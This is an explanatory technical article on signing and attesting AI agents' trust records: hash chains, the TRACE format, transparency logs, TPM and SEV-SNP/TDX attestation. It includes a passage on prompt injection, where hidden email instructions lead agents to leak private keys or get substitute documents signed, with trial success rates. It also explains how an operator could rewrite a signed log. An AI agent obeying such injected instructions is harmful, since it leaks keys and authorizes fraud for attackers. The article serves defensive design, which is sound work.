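# Hardware attestation and software-only signatures for trust records in AI systems

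## What is a trust record, and why does it matter who signs it?

A trust record is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an AI system ran, which policy it ran under, and what it did. So far, trust records are used mainly with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and calls software tools. The operator, who runs the system, produces the record, and outsiders such as auditors, customers and banks use it to check the operator's claims. What they can conclude depends heavily on how the record was signed. A signature made by ordinary software proves that someone held a certain key, and a protected chip can add evidence of which program held it.

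Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. On one run, the agent makes three tool calls to look up a supplier's bank details, match an invoice against an order, and send €40,000. The payment turns out to be fraudulent. Six weeks later, the company's bank asks which model was running and which payment policy was in force. The company's written policy blocks payments above €10,000 to a newly added account, so either that policy was not in force or the call got past it.

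The company will normally answer from its log, a file where a program adds a line for every event. Whoever administers the machine can edit or delete those lines or write a new file, and here the company has a financial interest in the answer. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), Imran Siddique writes that any record is "exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it". Siddique is an executive at OPAQUE, the company behind the record format described below. This matters even if the operator is honest, because malware that controls the machine can change the file just as the administrator can.

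Logs can also be incomplete without being falsified. Traefik Labs, which sells a gateway for agent traffic, argues that an investigator needs the policy behind each decision, the refusals as well as the approvals, and the names of both the person and the agent, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026). Today's configuration file doesn't show which policy was in force when a payment was made six weeks ago. Emile Vauge, the firm's founder, also raises the case in which the operator controls both the log and its signing key.

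Siddique argues that companies' existing tools can't settle the bank's question because they give a skeptical outsider nothing to check. Authorization systems decide whether a client may make a call, and tracing tools show the company's own staff what its systems reported. He thinks the need for checkable evidence became more pressing in July 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that many agents use to reach their tools, became stateless. Any request can now go to any server, so the three calls in the payment case might leave traces on three machines, none of which has a record of the whole transaction.

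Nobody has settled what evidence a payment agent should leave behind. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* covers an industry conference where an official from NIST, the US standards agency, described work still at the stage of looking for baseline requirements. A payments lawyer there welcomed the industry's protocols but thought long-term trust would need regulation.

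### Hashes, keys and protected hardware

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the file is a one-page policy or hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A bank that holds the hash of its approved payment policy can therefore check whether a copy has been altered, no matter who supplies it.

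A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers, called the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. No known practical method can work out the private key from the public one.

To make a digital signature, a program hashes the record and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the record is unchanged and the matching private key made the signature. The check doesn't show where the key was stored, which program used it, or whether the record is true. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the documentation of an open-source gateway that checks agents' tool calls, notes that anyone who holds a software signing key can therefore rebuild a valid-looking audit history afterwards. Hash chains and transparency logs make that harder, but only under certain conditions.

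A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed with another party's key, that the public key belongs to a particular owner. That other key may have its own certificate, forming a certificate chain that leads to a root key the checker already trusts. For example, AMD uses its root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for an individual processor's key.

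A measurement is a hash that a machine takes of code or configuration when loading it. If an attacker later alters the program in memory, it keeps its original measurement and still appears clean.

Two kinds of hardware can sign measurements. Both rely on a hardware root of trust, a key and measuring function built into a chip, which software on the machine should not be able to read or change. One, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores measurements of what a machine loaded and signs them on request. It does not isolate the running program, so an administrator may still be able to read or change that program's memory.

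In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor isolates an area of memory that the operating system and the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way, and the processor can sign a report of what the virtual machine contained at launch. AgenTrust rates the assurance from a TPM as medium and from SEV-SNP and TDX as high.

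### The roles in remote attestation

A signed measurement is of little use to a bank unless the bank knows whether the signing key sits in a real chip and which program the hash stands for. Remote attestation is the practice of producing evidence about a machine's state and having another party judge it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, named the parties in RFC 9334, its 2023 architecture document. TRACE, the record format used as the main example from here on, borrows those roles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

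The attester is the machine being judged, here the server that runs the company's payment gateway. It produces evidence, a hardware-signed report of measurements, for a verifier to judge. An endorser, usually the chip maker, gives the verifier endorsements, which are signed statements that a given attestation key belongs to its genuine hardware. A reference value provider, here whoever publishes the gateway's software release, supplies reference values, the measurements that approved code should produce. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values, applies an appraisal policy, and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the bank, uses that result and its own policy to decide whether to accept the company's account.

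RFC 9334 describes two ways for a relying party to get a verifier's result. In the passport model, the attester obtains the result from the verifier and passes it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends the raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. A bank that doubts the company has reason to prefer the background-check model, because the bank can then choose the verifier.

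The architecture allows one organization to fill several roles, which can weaken the assurance the bank receives. If the payment company runs the verifier and also supplies the reference values, the bank must take the company's word that the measured software was the approved gateway. The chip maker's endorsement still establishes that a genuine processor made the measurement.

A party can also be an attester in one check and a relying party in another. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, separates the perspectives of the cloud provider, the customer renting its machines, the application's developer or operator, and the end user. The payment company is an attester when the bank asks it questions, and a relying party when it checks whether its cloud provider has really given it a protected machine.

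### A TRACE record, field by field

TRACE stands for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. The format's page on the Python Package Index, a public repository of software packages, prints a sample record, and the agent in it happens to be a payments processor that made three tool calls. The sample in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* puts everything into one Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed claims about a device or program. Its main fields are these:

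| Field | What the sample holds | Whose statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The name of the production payments agent | Software, using a name from an identity service |
| Model | Provider, model name, version, hash of the weights | Software |
| Runtime | Platform (AMD SEV-SNP), measurement, an address for reference data | Hardware, if signed evidence backs it |
| Policy | Hash of the policy files, enforcement mode, version | Software; hardware evidence can cover the hash |
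| Data class | The label "confidential" | Software |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the transcript, a count of three calls | Software |
| Build provenance | Build service, assurance level, hash | The build service, before the run |
| Appraisal | The result "affirming", the verifier, its policy | The verifier |
| Transparency | A link to a registry entry | The registry |
| Confirmation key | A public key | Software; hardware evidence can cover the key |

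Only the runtime field describes hardware, and its entries are just text. Any program can write the name of an AMD platform followed by a plausible hash. The entries are credible only when backed by a report that the processor has signed. The sample does not include one, so the bank would need to get it separately or accept a verifier's result. The field also contains an address labeled `rim_uri`, which appears to refer to a reference integrity manifest, a list of approved measurements, but the sample address leads to AMD's service for chip certificates. In RFC 9334's terms, such a certificate is an endorsement, not a reference value. AMD can vouch for its processor, but it cannot know what hash the company's payment gateway should produce.

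The confirmation key can tie a record to a piece of hardware. According to AgenTrust, when cMCP, the gateway that serves as TRACE's reference implementation, runs in a TEE, the private half of the key stays inside the TEE. In developer mode, the gateway has no hardware protection, and the record has only a software signature.

For the bank, the policy field is probably the most useful one. The cMCP gateway measures its own code, policy files and configuration before it serves any calls, and on a TEE the processor's signed report covers those measurements. The bank can hash the policy that the company says it approved and compare the result with the hash in the record. It should also check the enforcement mode, because a record can have the right policy hash even if the gateway allowed a €40,000 payment that the policy forbade. The sample has "enforce", but cMCP also offers an advisory mode,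 which logs a refusal and lets the call proceed, and a silent mode, which evaluates the policy without blocking or logging anything.

The model field is weaker. It names a Claude model from Anthropic and includes a hash of the weights. Anthropic does not release its weights, so a company that calls Claude over the network cannot compute that hash and has to copy it from somewhere. A company that runs an open-weight model inside its own TEE could measure the file as it loads. Siddique says a cMCP record currently covers the tools called, the policy's decision on each call and the policy files loaded. That list does not include the model. So hardware evidence can support the answer to the bank's question about policy, but the bank has to trust the company or its supplier about the model.

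The subject field follows SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running software. It identifies the agent, but nothing in the sample identifies the person the agent acted for. This gap matters in a payment dispute, where the bank will want to know who authorized the transfer. Traefik's competing product tries to fill it by recording both the agent and the person.

The record holds a hash of the tool transcript and a count of the calls. If the company hands over the full transcript, the bank can confirm that it matches the record. Otherwise, the bank knows only that three calls were made. The version of the format that cMCP now uses improves on this by listing each call's tool name, data class and decision, but it still omits the amount and the recipient.

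The data class is a label somebody chose. The claim on PyPI that every field in a record is independently verifiable seems too strong for this field, because an outsider cannot use a hash or key to check whether "confidential" was the right label for the data.

The remaining fields contain statements from other parties. Build provenance follows SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built, and covers events before the agent started. The appraisal is the attestation result defined in RFC 9334, and "affirming" is the favorable outcome in the IETF draft from which TRACE takes the term. The sample shows no separate signature by the verifier, so the appraisal as printed is the record signer's report of what a verifier concluded. The transparency link leads to a public registry where entries can be added but not changed or removed.

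The sample record has the wrong year in its issue time. The time is stored as a count of seconds that converts to 23 June 2025, but the transparency link is dated 23 June 2026 and the model version is from October 2025. The error is harmless in an example, but a signature over the record would still pass its check with the wrong year inside. The signer's software supplies the issue time, as it does most of the record.

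### Origin, ownership and interests

OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates. OPAQUE sells software for running AI on sensitive data inside protected hardware. It introduced the format at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would provide vendor-neutral governance.

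The announcements of that day also named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work, and copies with that sentence still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The magazine does not explain why they did so. It is safe to say that the Linux Foundation hosts TRACE, but the coalition's role is unconfirmed.

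The format is new and still changing. The package page describes a draft v0.1, while cMCP's current documentation uses a v0.2 profile. Both are labeled "developer preview", with a warning that changes before v1.0 may break existing software. The package page lists Nvidia's H100 processors as supported in v0.1, but cMCP's documentation lists them as planned. An alternative to TRACE, IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), is a draft for records of agent conversations that builds on RFC 9334 and the same transparency architecture.

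OPAQUE stands to gain if customers come to expect hardware-backed records, and so do AMD and Intel, whose chips produce the evidence. Siddique openly describes a business model in which producing evidence stays free and open while vouching for it at scale is a commercial service, much as certificate authorities sell certificates in an open format. That service would fill in the appraisal field of a TRACE record. He concedes that a commercial authority brings back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that formats tend to drift toward the needs of their largest implementer. This doesn't make the technical claims wrong, but much of the public description of TRACE so far comes from parties with something to sell, which is a reason for caution about the broader promises.

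OPAQUE (2026) reports that the TRACE library passed 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. The package index counts a download whenever a machine fetches the file, and automated build systems may fetch the same file many times a day, so the figure doesn't establish even a minimum number of companies using TRACE for real transactions. OPAQUE's announcement names collaborators but no organization that runs TRACE in production.

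## What does a software-only signature prove?

A valid software-only signature proves that someone holding a particular private key signed exactly these bytes, and that the bytes have not changed since. It does not prove which program used the key, when, or whether the signed statements were true. In the payment case, the company could give the bank a record that passes every mathematical check but describes events that never happened.

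### Turning a record into signed bytes

A signature covers bytes, and the same record can be written as different bytes. cMCP's records are in JSON, a text format with named fields. One program might write the payment as 40000 and another as 4e4, or they might order the fields differently. People would read both versions the same way, but the hashes would differ. If the bank's software loaded the company's record and saved it again, a genuine signature could fail verification.

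The usual remedy is to convert the record to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it, before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, defines the form that cMCP uses. A program following the scheme removes spaces between elements, sorts fields by name at every level but keeps lists in their original order, writes numbers the way JavaScript does, and encodes the result in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In the document's example, 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.

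Small details can break a signature or hide a change. The scheme can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion exactly, so a 20-digit payment reference stored as a number may lose its last digits before anyone signs it. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such values as text. Unicode has two ways to store "é", and the scheme preserves whichever one it receives, so a supplier's name that looks identical on two screens can produce two hashes. The scheme also forbids two fields with the same name. Without that rule, the bank's software and an auditor's software might read different amounts from the same validly signed record.

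Once the record is in canonical form, the program hashes it and signs the result. cMCP uses Ed25519, a signature algorithm that does its own hashing internally. *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026) requires ECDSA, an older algorithm, applied to a SHA-256 hash. Emirdag wrote this open format for VERIDIC, a company with a proprietary service for storing agents' records. Both algorithms give the bank the same kind of assurance.

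### Linking and checking the entries

An agent's session can produce many log entries. If the gateway signed each one separately, someone could delete an entry and the remaining signatures would still pass. Gateways therefore link the entries in a hash chain:

`h_n = H(h_(n-1) || entry_n)`

Here H is the hash function, || joins two byte strings end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. Each hash depends on every entry before it, so one signature over the last hash covers the whole history. cMCP puts the chain's root, last hash and length into the record it signs. Emirdag's formula also includes the time of the action and the agent's identifier. It gives every part a fixed or stated length, which prevents two different sets of values from producing the same bytes when joined.

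To check a chain, the bank needs the entries, the signature and the public key. Under Emirdag's procedure, the bank's software recomputes the hash of each entry's contents, recomputes the chain hash from the previous one, verifies the signature, and confirms that the sequence numbers rise without gaps. These checks are fast. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives 1 to 3 milliseconds for an Ed25519 check in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces policy on agents purely in software.

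An unbroken sequence does not prove that nothing is missing, although Emirdag treats it as proof. The numbering has no gap if the gateway never logged an action or if the chain stops one entry early. A signed length, as in cMCP, prevents people without the key from removing entries from the end undetected.

The bank also needs a reason, independent of the record, to believe that the public key belongs to the company. Anyone can generate a new key pair, write the public key into a forged record and sign it with the private key. The signature passes, but the bank learns only that the record is consistent with itself. Emirdag has operators register their keys in advance, and cMCP's verification command lets the bank specify a key it trusts.

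### Rewriting a three-entry chain

Suppose that the gateway refused the agent's second tool call, so the agent paid the supplier without matching the invoice against an order. The log has three entries:

| Entry | Tool call | Decision | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up bank details | allowed | h_1 = H(h_0 \|\| entry_1) |
| 2 | Match invoice against order | denied | h_2 = H(h_1 \|\| entry_2) |
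| 3 | Send €40,000 | allowed | h_3 = H(h_2 \|\| entry_3) |

The gateway signs h_3. After the fraud comes to light, entry 2 is embarrassing for the company, and an administrator changes "denied" to "allowed".

If the administrator stops there, the bank's software will hash the new entry 2, get a value other than h_2, and reject the chain. An intruder who could edit the log but didn't have the key could recompute both affected hashes, giving h_2′ and h_3′, but couldn't sign h_3′. The old signature covers h_3, so the software would still reject the chain.

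The company has the key, so it can recompute h_2′ and h_3′, sign h_3′, and send the bank the three entries with the new signature. The bank's software starts from h_0 and computes h_1, h_2′ and h_3′, which match the record. The sequence numbers run from 1 to 3 and the signature is valid under the company's registered key, so every check passes. The file is identical to the one an honest gateway would have produced if it had allowed the second call.

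Now suppose the company had sent h_3 to an outside auditor when the session ended. Six weeks later, the bank asks the auditor for that value and compares it with h_3′. The two differ, so the bank knows the history has changed. To avoid detection, the company would need a false entry 2 that still led to h_3, which the hash function makes impractical to find. The auditor stores only 32 bytes and never sees the payment details.

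The comparison doesn't show which entry changed. If the auditor also held h_1 and h_2, the bank could see that h_1 still matched and h_2 didn't, which would point to entry 2. Even then, the bank could recover the word "denied" only by guessing the original entry exactly and checking the guess against the hash.

By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session, so the company could alter an entry before the session ended and send the auditor a hash of the altered chain. The gateway can also produce a record for every call, which leaves less time to alter an entry. But if the company's software writes a false "allowed" from the start, the auditor's copy won't expose it, because the copy can only reveal later changes.

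### Three gaps in software-only records

According to AgenTrust, a software-only gateway cannot rule out a rebuilt chain, a swapped policy, or a decision altered in memory.

In the policy case, an administrator replaces the policy files after the company has approved them. The gateway would normally detect this by hashing the files, but the check runs inside an operating system controlled by the administrator, who can alter it to report the approved hash while the gateway applies a looser policy. The bank then compares the hash in the record with the approved one, finds a match, and wrongly concludes that the €10,000 limit was in force. cMCP has a command that checks a policy's hash before deployment, which helps against honest mistakes but does not prevent or detect a later swap.

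An attacker can also change a decision after the policy engine has made it. If the engine includes a third-party component with a security flaw, the attacker can exploit it to run code in the same memory as the engine and change "deny" to "allow" before the gateway acts. The policy files and their hash are still correct, but the gateway lets the payment through, logs it as allowed and signs the entry. A hash chain can't detect this, because the change happens before the entry exists.

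Records can mislead even without an attack. Microsoft warns that if a developer adds its toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default while the dashboard still displays the status "governed". Microsoft also warns that the toolkit logs what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit permitted it, but doesn't check what happened afterwards. An entry that marks a payment as allowed is therefore weak evidence that the money moved, which the bank can check in its own ledger.

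### What outside parties can add

Some software measures are better than a signed log on the company's own server, and most of them give some of the evidence to a party the company doesn't control. They are quite good at exposing a rebuilt chain but help much less against a swapped policy or an altered decision.

Giving an auditor a hash works if the bank trusts the auditor. A transparency log, the kind of registry that the sample TRACE record links to, reduces the need for that trust because anyone with access can check that old entries haven't been removed or changed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published by the IETF as RFC 9943, describes a general design for such logs, known as SCITT. The company signs a statement, which could contain h_3, and submits it. The log's operator checks the statement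 against a registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. The bank can verify the receipt later without contacting the log.

Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single root hash remains. The log's operator can prove that h_3 is among a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, from which the bank can recompute the root. A dishonest operator could still show the bank one history and the auditor another, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. Independent witnesses make this hard to hide by signing and comparing the root hashes they receive.

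If the company registers h_3 promptly, a transparency log makes a rebuilt chain detectable. The log can't show which policy the gateway applied or whether someone altered a decision in memory, because its operator sees only the finished statement, possibly in encrypted form. Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't prevent dishonesty. The company might also leave embarrassing sessions out of the log. The bank could prevent this by refusing any payment that arrives without a receipt from the log.

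Registering the hash of the approved payment policy would settle any later argument about which policy the company had approved and when, but the bank still couldn't tell which policy the gateway ran.

A timestamping service is simpler than a transparency log and gives a weaker guarantee. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the company sends the service a hash, and the service signs it together with the current time. The company can't obtain a six-week-old timestamp for a chain it rewrote today. However, it could prepare a true version and a flattering version on the day of the payment, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it. In a transparency log, the bank could find both versions, as long as the two entries named the same session.

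Timestamps are also useful if a thief copies the signing key. From then on, the bank can't distinguish the company's signatures from the thief's, and might have to reject them all. With timestamps, it can still accept the signatures that were timestamped before the theft.

Emirdag proposes that an independent custodian receive each record soon after the agent acts. The custodian checks that the record's previous hash matches the hash of the last record it admitted, and issues a signed receipt. Once it has accepted entries 2 and 3, the company can't replace either of them in the custodian's copy. A transparency log gives the same protection, but here the bank has to trust a single custodian, which the company would probably be paying. The specification leaves open how software captures the agent's actions, so a custodian could end up preserving inaccurate records from a compromised gateway.

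#### Signed software and signed models

The package page for version 0.2.0 of *cMCP* has an example of build provenance. A signed statement ties the hash of the downloadable file to a specific GitHub release process and source code version. The page also links to an entry in Sigstore, a public system for signing software and logging the signatures. A customer can use these to confirm that it has the gateway AgenTrust's project released, and not a copy altered to approve every payment.

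This rules out one way for hostile code to get into the policy engine, which narrows the altered-decision gap. The gap remains because a genuine release may contain a vulnerable component, and the bank can't tell whether the company ran the genuine release at all. The page also lists the source repository as private, so at the time of release an outsider could see which version of the source the package supposedly came from but probably couldn't compare the package with that source.

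Model signing applies the same idea to a model's weights. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) points out that Sigstore's model signatures cover stored files but not the outputs of a running model. Sharif, who works at a British security company, proposes that a model's provider sign every output along with the model's name, a hash of its weights, a hash of the request and the time. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and is set to expire on 2 October 2026.

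Such signatures would address none of AgenTrust's three gaps, which are all in the gateway, but they would improve the model field of a TRACE record. The payment company now has to copy the name of a hosted model into the record. With Sharif's scheme, the bank would have the provider's own signed statement. The provider could still serve a cheaper model and sign the name of the expensive one. Sharif lists this as a threat, and the draft's record of each deployment includes a place for hardware evidence, presumably because a signature alone can't rule it out. The signature does add accountability, because the provider couldn't deny having made the statement if the substitution came to light.

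The draft's key management is also awkward for disputes that start late. Providers would replace their output-signing keys at least monthly and keep each old public key on a public list for another 30 days. If the provider replaced its key within 12 days of the fraudulent payment, the old key would be off the list when the bank asked its questions six weeks after the payment, and the bank would need to get it from the provider's archive.

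### Keeping the key in hardware

A private key in an ordinary file is easy to steal, especially when an AI agent can read files on the same machine. An attacker can tell the agent to send out the key by hiding instructions in an email or document it reads, a technique called prompt injection. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) cite an email prompt injection that extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes.

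A hardware keystore prevents this kind of theft by generating the key inside a chip and signing data for programs on the machine without ever giving them the key. A TPM can serve as a keystore, which makes it easy to confuse protecting a key with attesting code. A TPM attests code by signing measurements it has stored, but as a keystore it signs whatever an authorized program sends, and that signature contains no evidence about the program.

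Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, designed a system for agents that need to sign documents and code. An attacker who can't steal a key from a keystore may still persuade the agent to use it, so their system puts several checks in front of the keystore. It registers the agent, ties each session to the user's original instruction, and limits which tools the agent may use and how many signatures it may request. A second language model judges whether each request fits the instruction. The most important check is a commitment the operator makes before the agent reads any outside material. The operator registers the hash of the document it wants signed, and the system rejects every other document. If the operator can't name the document in advance, a person must approve the request.

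The researchers tested the system with 12 prompt-injection scenarios on three language models, running each scenario four times per model, for 144 trials. The attacks succeeded in 18.1 percent of trials without the added checks and in none with them. The researchers put the upper limit of the true success rate with the checks at 2.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The system also completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

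The trials without the checks are the most informative for trust records. In 108 of them, the agent had access to a keystore and the researchers had switched off every check in front of it. The reported rates imply that the agents got the wrong document signed in 18 of those trials, about one in six. The key was never at risk, and the signatures were valid. The other 36 trials used an ordinary key file, which the agents gave away eight times.

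The perfect score depends heavily on the commitment. In a separate test without commitments or human approval, the researchers gave the substitute document a plausible name, "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", and the language model acting as judge never blocked it in 60 trials. In the tests with human approval, the system counted an attack as blocked when nobody approved it before the time limit, so those results are weak evidence of whether a tired employee would have approved it.

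The evaluation includes less hardware testing than the paper's title suggests, because the security tests mostly used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. Sambrook and Sovio argue that the attack results would be the same on a real chip, since the checks don't depend on the keystore, and this seems right. But a real TPM took about 341 milliseconds per signature, compared with about 1 millisecond for SoftHSM. When 20 agents shared the TPM, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because the agents' sessions expired while they waited.

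A company could use the design to protect itself from a hijacked agent. Sambrook and Sovio suggest, for example, committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent opens an invoice, which might well have stopped the fraudulent payment. The design doesn't protect the bank from the company, because it relies on no attacker controlling the core of the operating system, which the company's own administrators control. The prototype's log also lacks a hash chain and signatures, which the researchers recommend adding for production use.

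If the company moved its gateway's signing key into a keystore, and the bank had good evidence that the key had never left the chip, the bank could dismiss the excuse that a thief had copied the key and forged the record elsewhere. But the company could still change entry 2 from "denied" to "allowed", compute h_3′ and send it to the keystore. The chip would sign those 32 bytes because they came from an authorized program, with no information about how the program had produced them.

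## What does hardware attestation add?

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software a machine loaded, and the bank can compare that software with the approved gateway. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects the program while it runs.

### How a TPM records what a machine loaded

A TPM contains Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. A program can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only ask the TPM to extend a register:

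`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

The gateway's log uses almost the same formula, but the company can rebuild that log from the beginning at any time. The registers that record startup begin at a fixed value, normally all zeros, and return to it only when the machine restarts.

A process called measured boot fills these registers. When the server powers on, the first piece of firmware hashes the rest of the firmware and extends a register with the result. The firmware hashes the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. Measured boot only keeps a record. A separate feature, Secure Boot, blocks software that lacks an approved signature.

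Suppose an administrator installs an altered boot loader. Let p be the register's value after the firmware measures itself, g the hash of the genuine boot loader, and b the hash of the altered one. A normal startup would leave H(p || g) in the register. This time the firmware extends the register with b before the altered loader runs, so the register holds H(p || b).

The altered loader now controls the machine and can extend the register with the genuine hash g, but that produces H(H(p || b) || g), which is still wrong. To restore the expected value, the administrator would need an x for which H(H(p || b) || x) equals H(p || g), and the hash function makes finding one impractical. The evidence of b stays in the register until the machine restarts.

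This works only if the program that takes each measurement records it correctly. Altered firmware could run the bad loader and extend the register with g, so the first firmware to run has to be difficult to replace.

To read the registers remotely, the bank's verifier sends the machine a random number. The TPM returns a quote, which is a signature over that number, a hash of the selected registers and a count of restarts. The random number stops the company from reusing an old quote. The company also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the extensions from the log, checks that they produce the signed hash, and compares each measurement with its reference value.

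The TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key, which cannot sign outside data that imitates a quote. The manufacturer gives each TPM an endorsement key with a certificate. A certificate authority can encrypt a challenge so that only a TPM holding both keys can decrypt it, which links the attestation key to a genuine chip.

### What AMD and Intel processors measure

AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, is hostile. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The processor also checks which virtual machine owns each page of memory, so the hypervisor can't substitute old or different data without causing a fault. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the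 keys, measures each virtual machine at launch and signs the attestation reports.

The launch measurement accumulates much like a TPM register. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the Secure Processor combines the current digest with the page's address, type, access permissions and a hash of its contents, then hashes the result with SHA-384 to get the new digest. Loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses therefore changes the final digest. The digest is fixed once the launch is complete.

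In a typical setup, the digest covers the virtual firmware, the kernel and its command line, the small file system the kernel starts from, and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover disks the virtual machine opens later or code it downloads. If the payment gateway is stored on an ordinary disk, an altered gateway produces the same launch digest as the genuine one.

AgenTrust's gateway addresses this by putting a digest of its startup measurements in a part of the report reserved for the guest (the software inside the virtual machine). But the guest can put anything there, so an altered gateway could supply the approved digest. The bank should therefore ask whether something covered by the launch measurement checked the gateway before it started.

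The finished report is about one kilobyte long. These are the fields most useful to the bank:

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch digest | Identifies the initial software |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the guest | Carries a random number or the hash of a key or document |
| Policy | Rules fixed at launch, including whether the host may debug the guest | Lets the bank reject unsafe settings |
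| Firmware versions | Versions of the Secure Processor's firmware and the processor's microcode | Lets the bank reject versions with known flaws |
| Platform information | Settings such as whether a startup memory check finished | Describes the condition of the machine |
| Chip identifier | A value unique to the processor | Identifies the physical chip |
| Signature | An ECDSA signature over the other fields | Shows which key signed the report |

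A valid signature proves, according to AMD's firmware specification, that the 64 bytes of report data came from the guest that the report identifies, but it doesn't prove that the data is true.

Each processor derives its signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from secrets that AMD built into the chip and from the versions of its firmware, so a firmware update produces a new key. The VCEK is the last link in AMD's certificate chain, below an intermediate key for each processor family. For cloud providers that don't want customers to identify individual chips, AMD offers another signing key whose certificate omits the chip identifier. Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equally good evidence of genuine AMD hardware.

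A customer can also sign the expected launch digest in advance. The Secure Processor compares that digest with the actual one at launch, and the report identifies the signing key. If the gateway's publisher did this for every release, the bank could check for the publisher's key instead of keeping a list of approved digests.

Intel's TDX works in broadly the same way. Software signed by Intel, running in a special processor mode, builds each protected virtual machine and records its launch measurement in a register called MRTD. Unlike SEV-SNP, TDX also provides four registers, called RTMRs, that the guest can extend with the TPM formula while running. These can cover a kernel or gateway loaded after launch, if software that has already been measured hashes it.

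TDX also produces its signature differently, in two steps. The processor first creates a report that only the same machine can authenticate. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in its own protected memory, then checks this report and signs a quote that outsiders can verify. Intel certifies a key for the particular processor and its firmware level, and that key certifies the quoting enclave's key, so the certificate chain ends at Intel's root. Like the AMD report, the TDX quote has 64 bytes for data the guest chooses.

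### Why the GPU needs its own check

The payment gateway runs on a CPU, but a company that hosts its own language model probably runs it on GPUs, which a CPU report doesn't describe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that in normal operation, the host's administrators can read and change an Nvidia GPU's memory and control registers. The company could therefore run approved software in a protected virtual machine and still leave the model exposed on an ordinary GPU.

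In the confidential mode Nvidia introduced with its H100 generation, the GPU blocks most of this access and encrypts traffic between itself and the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host. Of the fields they read, 7.94 percent returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 fields) with it on. Nvidia hasn't published what those 1,042 fields do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay accessible.

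Each GPU has a device key fused into it during manufacture. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies the attestation key with the device key. A verifier inside the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

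The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 measurement records. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the records. If they match, the software in the virtual machine can let the GPU start work.

A GPU report also isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't identify the program that sends the GPU its instructions. The bank needs both reports and a reason to believe they describe the same system. Otherwise, the company could combine a good CPU report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. Secret Network, which offers protected virtual machines, links the two reports by placing the random number from the GPU's attestation in the CPU report's data field. The bank still has to trust that the measured software requested the GPU report from the GPU it actually uses.

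Even when both reports are valid, the link between the processors isn't fully protected. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. A hostile host might alter that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers describe this as a possible partial weakness in integrity and did not demonstrate that it changed a model's output.

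### What each kind of evidence stops

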